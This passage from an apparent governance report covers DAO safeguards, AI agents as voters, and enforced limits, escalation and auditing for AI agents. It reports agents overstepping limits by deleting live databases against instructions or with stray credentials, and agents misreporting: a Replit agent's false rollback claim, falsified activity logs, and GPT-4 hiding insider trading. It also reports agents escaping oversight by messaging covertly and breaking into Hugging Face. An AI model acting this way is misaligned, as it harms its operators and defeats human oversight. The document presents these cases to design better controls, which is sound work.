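LlamaRisk also wants an independent reviewer to work out, before any new agent gets authority, what would happen if the agent made the most extreme update its limits allow. This review looks for dangerous updates the agent could make in future, while simulation checks only the one it is about to make. At the refund desk, where the agent can pay up to $50 without approval, the reviewer would assume that it paid $50 on all of the month's 10,000 requests. The retailer could use the total, $500,000, to decide whether it also needs a monthly limit.

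The third proposal is an independent co-signer for updates, a role LlamaRisk offered to take. LlamaRisk had a stake in the proposal, since the DAO pays it and the role would give it more influence. The benefit also depends on how the co-signer checks updates. Someone who glanced at 1.1919 and a recent date might well have approved them, much as the testers in the Claude Code study approved dangerous commands. A co-signer who ran a separate simulation would have seen the problem, but mainly because of the simulation.

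Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the system and attributed the incident to a gap between its software and the smart contract. It planned to check that no update could push the cap below the current rate plus a margin for growth. It also planned for the software to choose an older date to match whenever the contract limited the rate. Based on the figures above, any date from about four to six months back would have kept the cap above the market rate and passed the contract's checks.

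A member of Aave's forum asked whether a sudden fall in the price should pause liquidations. Chaos Labs objected that the cap sometimes has to be below the reported rate to reject a manipulated price. This is a fair objection to a general pause, which could also leave Aave with bad loans during a real crash. The objection is weaker against a check that runs only when the settings are updated. If the market is calm and a change of settings alone would cut the price by 2.85%, the contract could reject the change and still block a manipulated price later.

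TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed that the DAO refund the borrowers 513 ether. Recoveries from some of those who had profited reduced the DAO's expected cost to about 317 ether. One member supported the refund but warned that contractors have little reason to test carefully if the treasury always pays for their mistakes. He wanted Chaos Labs to repay the DAO.

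Chaos Labs stopped working for Aave the following month, and its automated updates ended on 8 April. According to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management*, LlamaRisk and Aave Labs took over and made the changes by hand, and both have to sign each one. This gave LlamaRisk the co-signing role it had asked for, but it still planned to return to automated updates on a different system. Manual control also has risks, since the price cap had become outdated during the years before the agent took over.

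### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | How it works | Where it could have helped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on changes | Limits how far one update can move a setting | Against a hijacked or faulty update system | A large correction takes several steps |
| Timelock | Delays execution after approval | Beanstalk and Build Finance | Repairs wait too |
| Emergency guardian | Lets a small group pause functions or cancel a decision | Compound, if its powers had covered rewards | Members must trust a few people |
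| Quorum | Requires a minimum number of votes | Small takeovers that few members notice | Ordinary decisions may fail for lack of voters |
| Earlier record of holdings | Counts only tokens held before a set date | Beanstalk | Recent buyers cannot vote on current proposals |

Caps work much like an ordinary firm's spending limits, but the Aave case shows that a cap can make a correct change harmful if it holds back only one of two settings that depend on each other. The contract should change both settings or neither.

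Aave's three-day rule could also give a false sense of security. It was called a timelock on the forum, but it only set a minimum time between updates and did not delay any particular one. Rekt reports that the agent's first update took effect one block after Chaos Labs submitted it, or about 12 seconds on Ethereum. Anyone assessing such a system needs to check how long people have between seeing a change and the change taking effect.

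A long timelock protects members against a bad decision, but it also prolongs the harm from faulty code. A DAO can avoid part of this conflict by letting guardians pause payments at once while keeping the delay for any decision to move money or change the rules. Guardians could then stop the system without being able to take its funds. They could still abuse a pause, for example by blocking withdrawals, so it should expire unless members vote to extend it.

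Even a justified pause affects people who did nothing wrong. After an attack involving the token rsETH in April 2026, Aave froze rsETH and later stopped new loans of a widely used form of ether on several networks, according to Value The Markets' *Aave Reports on rsETH Exploit Fallout and Potential Bad Debt Risks*. This limited the possible damage, but it also prevented people with no connection to the attack from borrowing that form of ether.

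Quorums are hard to set when few people vote. If holders of 15% of tokens normally vote, a quorum of 20% would block almost everything, while one of 5% would let a small group decide. Shreves, in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, cites an estimate that an attacker needs only about 7.65% of all tokens when turnout is 15%. That assumes the attacker buys from people who would otherwise have voted. If the attacker buys from people who never vote, and the usual 15% all vote against the proposal, the attacker needs more than 15%, which roughly doubles the price of a takeover.

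### AI agents as voters

Low turnout has led several projects to try AI agents as voters. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) calls the experiment by Capponi and colleagues the most systematic evaluation so far. Their agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, read 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, along with forum discussions, voting patterns and market data. For each one, it chose the option it judged best for the DAO's long-term growth, but its votes didn't count.

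The agent's choice matched the final outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average human who had voted at least five times. The size of this gap depends on the method of comparison. Combining the results that Capponi and colleagues report for each type of proposal gives about 88% for humans. Most proposals were also easy to predict, because the winning option received 94% of the votes on average.

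On 156 closely contested proposals, the agent matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time. On those with two options it matched 58%, a rate that random guessing could have produced. It tended to agree with the majority of individual voters more than with the large token holders. A community worried about the influence of rich members might welcome this, but it also means the agent would often have voted for the losing side.

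Agreement with past outcomes does not show that a vote was wise. Token prices rose after roughly half of the agent's choices, about as often as after the DAOs' own choices. An agent that reliably predicts the majority adds little when the majority is right, and it offers no protection when somebody has bought the majority, as happened at Build Finance.

The Event Horizon project used AI agents to cast real votes. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, lent the project 7 million of its ARB tokens to give ordinary members more say. Event Horizon reported that its average number of voters per proposal rose from about 7 to 15. Shreves gives the target as 2,625 participants. The project then switched to AI agents, which cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal.

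Members objected that they had never approved the switch. L2BEAT, a research group that had voted for the original plan, asked them to decide. According to L2BEAT, Event Horizon's pool was then the DAO's 19th-largest delegate, almost entirely because of the tokens from the treasury. The members cut the loan to 100,000 ARB, and *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* records that the other 6.9 million were going back to the treasury. The forum shows that members voted for this reduction, although Shreves says that the arrangement simply expired.

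The dispute was more about authority than about the quality of the agents' votes. Shreves concludes from it that if an organisation measures participation by counting votes, software can meet the target without any more people taking part. Eighty agents built on the same model may also share its mistakes, so a quorum they fill is much weaker evidence of support than the votes of eighty people.

A trial on Polkadot, another blockchain, gives three language models one combined vote. Its developer, Karim, called it a social experiment in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, when he was applying to a programme through which the Web3 Foundation delegates Polkadot votes to others. The foundation delegated some votes to the system. *Cybergov V0* explains the reasoning for using three models. If each model is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right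 more often than one alone. If each were right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 65% of the time, but only 60% if all three made the same errors.

The more useful part of the design is its record, which lets members check how the system reached a vote. The system runs the models on public servers and publishes a digital fingerprint of their inputs and outputs, so outsiders can detect tampering. It abstains when a proposal relies heavily on linked documents, since someone could change those later. People who disagree with a vote can publicly ask for another. Karim leaves open whether the votes will be good, and he argues that today's AI should not govern alone.

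In February 2026 Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed giving each member a personal agent that learns their preferences and votes accordingly (BeTrueCore, *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*). This would at least spread the votes among agents with different instructions. BeTrueCore, which has a rival project, would rather protect human voters' privacy so that they feel free to vote as they wish.

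### The case for "code is law"

Some blockchain supporters hold that "code is law", meaning that whatever a smart contract does is the correct result, even if its programmers did not intend it. On this view, The DAO's attacker used the contract as written, and the fork broke the rules.

The case for a contract that nobody can override is that it treats a stranger and a friend of the founders alike. Everyone can read the terms in advance, and no official can change them after seeing who has lost. This matters most to people who have good reason to distrust their courts or government. Robodebt ran for years without a legal basis because officials could ignore the limits on their own power, and code can stop them from doing so.

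Past rescues also support the argument for a rule without exceptions. The DAO's investors got their ether back because the fund was large and important to Ethereum. Build Finance's members got nothing, and MakerDAO's token holders voted not to compensate the borrowers who had lost their ether. Aave's borrowers had the backing of a rich treasury and a company with a reputation to protect. If exceptions depend on the victims' influence, a rule without them may be fairer, and it also gives everyone a reason to test the code before trusting it with money.

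Most members cannot read the code well enough to agree to everything it might do. The DAO's own programmers missed the flaw in its code, so it is hard to argue that 11,000 investors accepted it. Strictly enforcing the code as written also rewards whoever finds a mistake first, at the expense of people who relied on the contract's obvious purpose. Courts can make arbitrary exceptions, but they have to give reasons, and the loser can appeal.

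The view fits a simple contract that nobody can change and that uses no outside data. Few DAOs work that way, because their members can vote to replace the code, and services such as Aave depend on prices and settings from outside the contract. Borrowers could read Aave's smart contract, but the program that chose its new settings ran on Chaos Labs' own computers, and neither they nor LlamaRisk could inspect it.

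## Setting the agent's limits and its rules for escalation

Unlike a smart contract, which can only take actions written into its code, an AI agent can try anything its tools and passwords allow, so the organisation has to build limits into the systems the agent uses. It also needs rules for when the agent should escalate a case. The limits come first because they still work when the agent fails to notice that it should stop.

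### What an instruction is worth

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. A "code and action freeze" was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. It deleted the live database anyway, according to Fortune (2025), along with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

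The agent wrote that it had panicked, but this is poor evidence of what went wrong because a language model can make up reasons for its behaviour. The freeze clearly did not remove the agent's access to the live database. Replit's chief executive later announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones. An agent that can reach only the development database cannot delete the live one, however it interprets its instructions.

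A similar deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in April 2026. Its founder, quoted by PC Gamer, said that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials did not match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an unrelated access token, a kind of digital key, and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

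The hosting company, Railway, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect at once. Early reports said the backups were gone too, but Railway had kept separate copies and restored all the data. It also extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

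Anonymous Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 by deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but the engineer working with it reportedly had broader permissions, according to Gizmodo. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon says it now requires peer review for access to live systems. Even if Amazon is right about the cause, its explanation supports enforced limits, because the two-person rule failed once a single account could bypass it.

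In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described another such incident, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, notes that OWASP, a software security body, now ranks "excessive agency" third among the dangers of AI applications, up from sixth.

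These cases don't show how often agents ignore instructions, because nobody reports the times an agent obeys. Instructions probably prevent most mistakes. But suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests a month for more than $50, and follows the instruction "never pay more than $50 without approval" in 99.9% of them. It will still break the rule about once a month, and the instruction doesn't limit how much it pays when it does. If the payment system itself rejects unapproved refunds above $50, no money is paid when the agent makes this mistake.

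### Limits that the systems enforce

An agent should have only the access that its task requires. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes the choice of tools from "tool fencing", which restricts the records a tool can reach and the values it accepts. The tool checks each request, so it rejects a forbidden one even if somebody has tricked the agent into making it. The retailer's refund tool, for example, could accept only an order number and an amount, then look up the customer's original payment method itself, so the agent would have nowhere to enter a fraudster's account number.

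The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody meant it to use, so an organisation also has to consider what an agent can find. The retailer should give its agent a separate account on a machine that holds no other passwords, and have someone search that machine for stray keys before the agent starts work.

Agents may also look for a way around their limits. Bolling recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 instances of an OpenAI system found an unapproved way to exchange messages, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's security team took three days to realise that its own agents were responsible. The system came from a pool used for security testing, so it was more likely to probe defences than a refund agent would be.

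Caps limit how much damage an agent can do before anyone notices. The refund desk's $50 cap does not stop repeated payments, so the desk also needs a cap per customer and a cap on the daily total. Suppose the agent normally pays out $4,000 a day without sign-off and the retailer caps the daily total at $6,000. If a fault began on a Friday and nobody noticed until Monday morning, the loss could not exceed $18,000 over the three days.

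A system that enforces a cap should reject the whole action instead of trimming it, as Aave's price update showed. If the payment system paid $50 of an $80 refund and closed the case, the customer would be $30 short. Once the agent reaches its daily cap, the remaining requests should go to a person. Otherwise, a fraudster could use up the cap in the morning, and honest customers would be refused refunds in the afternoon.

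Companies have long divided the power to request, approve and make a payment among different employees, so that no single employee can invent a supplier and pay it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to all these systems can undo that separation. A convincing fake invoice would be enough to make even an honest agent pay a fraudster.

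At the refund desk, the agent could request a refund, and a fixed program could approve it after checking the warehouse scan and the caps. The payment system would pay only what the program had approved. For larger refunds, a clerk would take the program's place. Each part needs its own credentials, because an agent that can read the approval program's key can approve its own requests.

Safin and Balta also recommend "write staging", in which the agent creates a draft or pending entry that takes effect only after a separate step. The retailer could hold bank refunds overnight, much as a DAO's timelock delays a decision, and cancel any it found to be wrong.

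Finally, a short list should name the actions the agent must never take. For the refund agent, these might be changing its own limits, deleting records of its decisions, paying an account other than the one the customer used, and marking a customer as a suspected fraudster. Even a longer list would have gaps. For example, a ban on deleting databases might not cover deleting the storage volume that holds one. The systems should therefore refuse any action the organisation has not expressly permitted. The list then guards against someone later granting a dangerous permission by accident.

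### When the agent should escalate

Within its limits, the agent will still meet cases that it should not decide. Seven triggers cover most of them.

| Trigger | Example at the refund desk | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A refund above $50 | Fixed rule in the payment system |
| No rule covers the case | The kettle was a gift, and the giver and the recipient both want the refund | The agent's judgement |
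| Conflicting evidence | The courier recorded a delivery, but the customer's photograph shows an empty doorstep | Automatic comparison of records, plus the agent's judgement |
| Low confidence | The agent puts its chance of being right below a set level | A score and a threshold |
| Signs of manipulation | A message contains commands for the agent, or mentions an approval that is not in the records | A separate filter and a check of the records |
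| A vulnerable person | The customer mentions a bereavement or has no money for food | Existing records, key words and the agent's judgement |
| A request for a human | The customer asks to speak to someone | Fixed rule, with no attempt to talk the customer out of it |

Vulnerability is easy to miss because people may not mention it. In the Australian benefits system, many job seekers did not say why they could not meet their requirements until they spoke to an official. A benefits agency should therefore check what it already knows about a claimant as well as what the claimant has written this time.

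### Fixed triggers and the agent's own judgement

A fixed trigger fails when a case is unusual in a way nobody anticipated. A $30 refund for a kettle that gave someone an electric shock is below the limit. People can also learn the limit and claim $49 to stay under it. And because the trigger doesn't depend on how clear a case is, it sends staff many easy ones. Its errors are at least predictable, so the retailer can find them by examining the rule.

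The agent's own judgement can identify a customer's report of an electric shock as a case to escalate, but it tends to fail where it is most needed. An agent that misreads the refund policy has no reason to doubt its answer, so the same mistake causes both the wrong decision and the failure to escalate. If a customer falsely claims that a manager has approved a refund and the agent accepts this, it also has no reason to escalate. Whether the agent fails can depend on how a message is worded, which makes these failures harder to find.

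Safin and Balta describe a public body that uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. Its designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch, but decided against it once the sorting became accurate enough. The agent now sends an item to an expert only when its confidence in the classification is low. This is sensible because a department that receives the wrong document can notice and pass it on. Safin and Balta give no error rates, so the example does not show how well the arrangement works.

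An organisation can let either method escalate a case or require both. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system in which signals from the conversation can prompt a handover, but it happens only if a fixed policy allows it. This avoids needless handovers, but it also prevents necessary ones when either part gets the case wrong. Suppose fixed triggers catch 60% of the cases that need a person, the agent's judgement catches 50%, and they miss cases independently. Then 80% of those cases reach a person if either method is enough, but only 30% do if both are required. The retailer should let either method escalate a case when an error could be serious.

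### Choosing a confidence threshold

If an agent escalates every case in which its confidence is below a threshold, raising the threshold means it decides fewer cases and gets a smaller share of them wrong. The table shows how this might work at the refund desk if confidence were the only trigger, the agent's confidence were accurate, and staff decided every escalated case correctly.

| Escalate below | Cases escalated | Errors avoided | Errors remaining | Error rate on the agent's own decisions |
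|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2.0% |
| 91% | 800 | 104 | 96 | 1.0% |
| 94% | 1,000 | 120 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 98% | 2,000 | 160 | 40 | 0.5% |

The agent escalates the riskiest cases first, so reviewing further cases prevents fewer errors per hour of staff time. If each case takes 15 minutes, staff spend about 1.9 hours per error avoided on the first 800 cases and about 5.4 hours on the next 1,200.

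*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the earlier break-even rule gives the cheapest threshold if the agent's confidence is accurate. If staff catch every error, that threshold is 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of a wrong action). If an escalated case costs the retailer $9 in staff time, the threshold should be about 78% for a typical $40 error, 91% for a $100 error, 94% for $150 and 98% for $450. A single threshold for the whole desk would therefore send too many small cases to staff or too few large ones.

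### How well agents know when to stop

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested eight language models, most of them small, on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In the main test, it also saw how accurate a simple rule was for that type of case. The researchers estimated how accurate the rule had to be for each model to act half the time. The figure was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same company. Neither size nor family predicted how readily a model escalated, so a retailer that switches models could see its escalations multiply or almost disappear even if its instructions stay the same.

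The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons, or 66%. If an agent overstates its chance of being right by five percentage points, a threshold of 91% works like one of 86%. An accurate average can also be misleading. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some judgements about abusive comments.

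When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A smaller model trained to calculate the expected cost chose correctly almost 100% of the time, even on a type of decision left out of its training. But its score fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure. An agent at a real refund desk would have to estimate that figure itself, which is the hard part.

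Other tests from 2026 had similar results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) also found that agents were overconfident on average about their results on long, specialised tasks, and that more reasoning made almost no difference. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a known error rate, but not work out its own.

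*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested whether agents notice when they lack information. The agents completed 75% to 89% of tasks when given all the information they needed, but only 4% to 24% when some was withheld and they had to decide whether to ask for it. Most refund requests are not missing a crucial fact, so the drop at the retailer would be much smaller. The result still suggests that it is risky to rely on the agent to notice when no rule covers a case.

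Agents can also ask too often, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Andon's business trial, so the retailer should test its own agent rather than assume it errs in one direction. It can run past requests through the agent, group the answers by stated confidence, and count how many in each group were right. If the agent is right on only 88% of the answers it rates at 95%, the retailer should treat a rating of 95% as 88%. Kaddour and colleagues got the most accurate estimates by telling agents to look for bugs in the work, so having the agent argue against its own decision before rating it may help.

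### Staffing the escalations

If the refund agent escalates 8% of requests, staff receive 800 cases a month. At 15 minutes each, these take 200 hours, or about 1.4 staff at 140 working hours a month. At 20%, staff receive 2,000 cases, which take 500 hours, or about 3.6 staff. An escalated case takes much longer than a $3 review because the clerk investigates it and makes the decision herself.

Two clerks could handle 1,120 cases a month, which is comfortable at 8%. If a faulty batch of kettles raised the number to 1,400, 280 customers would still be waiting at the end of the month. Borrowing staff from elsewhere is safer than lowering the confidence threshold, which would clear the queue but give the agent more freedom just when unfamiliar cases were arriving.

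The escalation rate may be far higher than planned. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao. Some of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries while they served other customers themselves. The agent had 11,069 chats, and workers took over in 65% of them. At the refund desk, that rate would require almost 12 staff. Agents have improved greatly since 2024, but the retailer should still measure the rate in a trial before it reduces its staff.

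The experiment also provides evidence on when a person should take over. Wang and colleagues compared the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Change in rating, on a five-point scale | Change in repeat contacts within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated it because the agent could not solve the problem | 44% | No clear change | No clear change |
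| Software escalated it because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 9% | Down 0.93 | Up 6 percentage points |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | Down 0.52 | Down 3 points, though the evidence is weak |
| Nobody took over | 35% | Down 0.86 | No clear change |

Workers who took over from the agent late, once the customer was frustrated, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suspect that these workers saw little hope of rescuing the conversation. However, the comparison probably makes late takeovers look worse than they are, because some customers are hard to please whoever answers. The researchers matched chats on factors such as the type of problem, but could not know which of the other customers would have become frustrated with an agent. It still makes sense to escalate after the second failed answer instead of waiting for the customer to get angry.

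Supervising the agent did not distract workers from their other customers, whose ratings rose slightly, by 0.09 points. This result favours giving clerks a mix of escalated and ordinary cases, which also maintains their skills. Dedicated supervisors might step in sooner, but they would spend all day with people the agent had already failed to help.

### Handing over a case

The clerk should receive the customer's own words, the records the agent consulted, the relevant policy clause and the reason for the escalation, so that the customer does not have to explain the problem again. She also needs to know what the agent has already done or promised, since the retailer may have to honour it.

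The clerk must have more power than the agent, or the escalation achieves nothing. The retailer might let her pay refunds of up to $500, ask for more evidence, and make exceptions to the policy. Larger refunds would go to a named manager. The agent must treat the clerk's decision as final, and must not keep rewording and resubmitting a refused request until somebody approves it.

Deadlines should depend on the harm that waiting could do. The retailer might allow two working days for an ordinary dispute and an hour for a customer who has asked for a human. A report of a fire needs an answer within minutes, even at night. While it waits for the person on call, the agent could send a pre-approved safety message telling the customer to unplug the kettle and stop using it.

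### If nobody answers

A deadline will eventually pass without a decision, so the organisation has to choose in advance whether the agent's proposed action then waits, lapses or goes ahead.

Waiting for a person to decide suits cases where wrongly approving or refusing a request would be expensive but a delay would not, such as the $2,000 refund for a faulty cooker. If the deadline passes without a decision, the case should go to a deputy, then to the accountable owner. Otherwise, the delay can become a refusal that nobody has to justify.

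If nobody answers an escalation, the agent should by default refuse the action when it is irreversible or the agent suspects manipulation. A payment to a new bank account should not go out just because the clerk who would have checked it was ill. The retailer should tell the customer that it has not yet decided, so that its staff's failure to reply does not count against her. If an agency wants to stop someone's benefit, the claimant should keep receiving it until a person has looked at the case.

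Letting the agent proceed if nobody objects is most justified when the sum is small, staff can reverse the action, and a delay would hurt the customer more than an error would hurt the organisation. For example, the agent could issue store credit for a returned $60 kettle if the warehouse has scanned it and nobody has objected within two days. A fraudster could exploit this default by flooding the desk with claims until staff fell behind, so the daily cap should also apply to payments made this way.

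### Signs of too much or too little escalation

The share of escalated cases in which staff change the agent's proposed answer helps show whether the escalation triggers are well set. In the threshold example, the agent would have been wrong on 13% of the 800 cases it escalated, compared with 2% of all requests. If careful clerks changed only 2% of the escalated cases, the triggers would be no better than picking cases at random. If they changed half, the threshold would probably be too low, because the agent is probably wrong almost as often on the cases just above it. The retailer should leave out cases escalated only for their amount, since those are escalated because an error would be expensive, not because one is likely.

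A low rate of changes may also mean that the clerks have stopped reading the cases. Too much escalation produces the same approval fatigue as routine sign-off, so the retailer should check how long clerks spend on each case. A growing queue and frequent missed deadlines are signs that the agent is escalating more than staff can handle.

Too little escalation is harder to see because it looks like efficiency. One warning sign is an escalation rate that falls after a model update although the requests have not changed. Another is a rate that stays flat when the retailer introduces a new product or policy, since the change ought to raise questions. Other signs are customers who ask for a human several times before they get one, or who are furious by the time a clerk takes over. A cluster of refunds just below $50 suggests that people have found the limit. The retailer can also test the agent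 by submitting invented requests that should set off each trigger and counting how many reach a clerk.

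## Checking decisions afterwards, hearing appeals and stopping the system

Escalation only helps with cases that the agent or a fixed trigger picks out. If the refund agent escalates 8% of requests, its other 9,200 decisions a month take effect before anyone reviews them. The retailer can find errors in them only afterwards, by checking a sample and listening to customers who object. It also needs a way to stop the agent and correct its mistakes.

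### What a decision record should contain

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing records by whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from them alone. For the trading agents in the survey, this requires time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the intention and authority behind the order, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study reviewed recorded three of these five items.

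Suppose a customer asks on 3 July to return a kettle that the courier delivered on 29 May, 35 days earlier. The policy allows 30 days, so the agent refuses. The record might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's message, 3 July, 09:14; the delivery date, 29 May | Web form; courier's system |
| Rule | Returns policy, version 12, clause 4 | Policy database |
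| Model | Version of the model, its instructions and its tools | Software that runs the agent |
| Authority | Permission to refuse late claims, with its expiry date | Register of authority |
| Action | Refusal, 3 July, 09:16 | Email system |
| Human involvement | None | Case system |
| Stated reason | "The claim arrived after 30 days" | The agent |

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) also records the result of every rule the software checked, and a unique number that links the request to its record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends naming the exact policy clauses behind a decision, so that policy writers can find the clause responsible for a disputed result. In its design, staff correct a record by adding a new one and never overwrite the original.

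A version number helps only if somebody can connect the code to the policy it is meant to implement. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) describes a review that tried to trace the rules in Australia's benefit software back to law and policy, years after the software had started penalising people.

Software other than the agent should record the agent's actions, and the agent should have no means of changing the entries. In July 2026, agents under evaluation falsified their activity logs, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

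A log can be unaltered and still omit some of an agent's actions, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out. Digital signatures can help show that nobody has altered a log, but not that it includes every action. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from a chat window and the mail server shows a delivery, but the system that issues permissions has no record of an approval. If that system's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. For another email, the firm has lost an hour of permission records, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it.

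The retailer can similarly compare the decision log with its bank statements to find payments with no recorded decision and approved refunds that were never paid. An early version of the agent in Anthropic's office shop promised refunds that it never processed, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

The EU AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but errors can take much longer to discover. In October 2026, DEWR began inviting compensation claims for cancellations dating back to December 2020. The retailer should keep its records for at least as long as a customer can bring a claim, and limit who can read them because they contain personal details. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes showing an affected person only the action that concerns them, its basis, who is responsible and how to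 seek a remedy. Auditors would also see versions, permissions and overrides.

### Why the agent's own reasons are not enough

The record should include the agent's stated reason as a claim to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which persuade the reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and was given inside information. In most runs it traded on the information, and it usually hid this from its manager, so an auditor who relied on its reports would have accepted a false account.

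An explanation can also be wrong when nothing is being concealed. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), language models explained another model's scores, using a calculation of how much each factor had counted. Two small models correctly described whether a factor had helped or hurt the person only 71% to 76% of the time. In German credit data, for example, having no checking account could, surprisingly, count in an applicant's favour, and one model never described this correctly. A rejected applicant who believed such an explanation might spend her appeal arguing about the wrong factor.

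Explanations still have some use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict the models' behaviour on average, although a few misled every model that used them to predict. An auditor can use the agent's reason to decide where to look first, then check the delivery date in the courier's system.

Rerunning a case doesn't show whether the original decision was right. Ren and colleagues cite tests on financial tasks in which leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. Smaller models repeated theirs almost perfectly but were only 20% to 42% accurate. If the refund agent refuses a claim in July and pays it in a rerun, somebody has to read the policy to find out which decision was right.

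### How many decisions to check

In an audit, a person checks a random sample of past decisions against the policy. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

The refund agent normally gets 2% of requests wrong, so a monthly sample of 300 should contain about six errors. Because the number varies by chance, the retailer has to choose how many errors will raise an alarm. If it chooses 11, it will have a false alarm in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm will go off in only about 65% of months. The chance of two months passing without an alarm is then about 12%, and in that time the agent would make 400 more errors than usual.

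A larger sample detects more but costs more. The table assumes a careful check at $10 per case.

| Cases checked each month | Errors that raise an alarm | False alarms at the normal 2% | Chance of detecting 4% in a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 37% | $1,000 |
| 300 | 11 | 4% | 65% | $3,000 |
| 600 | 19 | 4% | 87% | $6,000 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 3% | 97% | $10,000 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. If she misses half, a true error rate of 4% appears to be 2%, and with 300 cases the alarm goes off in only about 4% of months. The retailer can measure how many errors she misses by planting known ones, as it would to test clerks who sign off decisions.

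The retailer should also worry if the auditor finds no errors in a month. If the agent's error rate is still 2%, a sample of 300 decisions has only about a 0.2% chance of containing no errors, so either the agent has improved a great deal or the auditor has stopped reading the decisions.

Ren and colleagues suggest that an AI model could do some of this work. They would give it read-only access to the records, choose it from a different model family than the agent's, and make it cite a record for every finding. A person would sign off the results. Their caution is justified, because AI monitors in one of the studies they review became less accurate when the researchers removed names that gave away each trading agent's role.

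### What a random sample misses

If the agent refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 requests, only about 60 of the 300 sampled cases will be refusals. If the error rate for refusals then triples from 2% to 6% while the rate for payments stays at 2%, the overall rate rises to 2.8%, and the alarm goes off in about 22% of months. A sample of 300 refusals, with the same alarm at 11 errors, would detect the change about 97% of the time.

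The retailer might also target refunds just below $50 and cases where the customer wrote again after a refusal or a rerun gave a different answer. It should not wait for a financial loss before reviewing decisions. Ren and colleagues cite a study of attacks on trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so reviewing only the decisions that lost money would have missed many of the manipulated ones.

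Errors found in targeted checks need to be counted separately from those found in random samples. If 100 doubtful cases contain 12 errors and 300 random ones contain six, the combined error rate is 4.5%. Anyone comparing that with the usual 2% from random samples would think the agent had become much worse, although its performance had not changed.

### Testing again after a change

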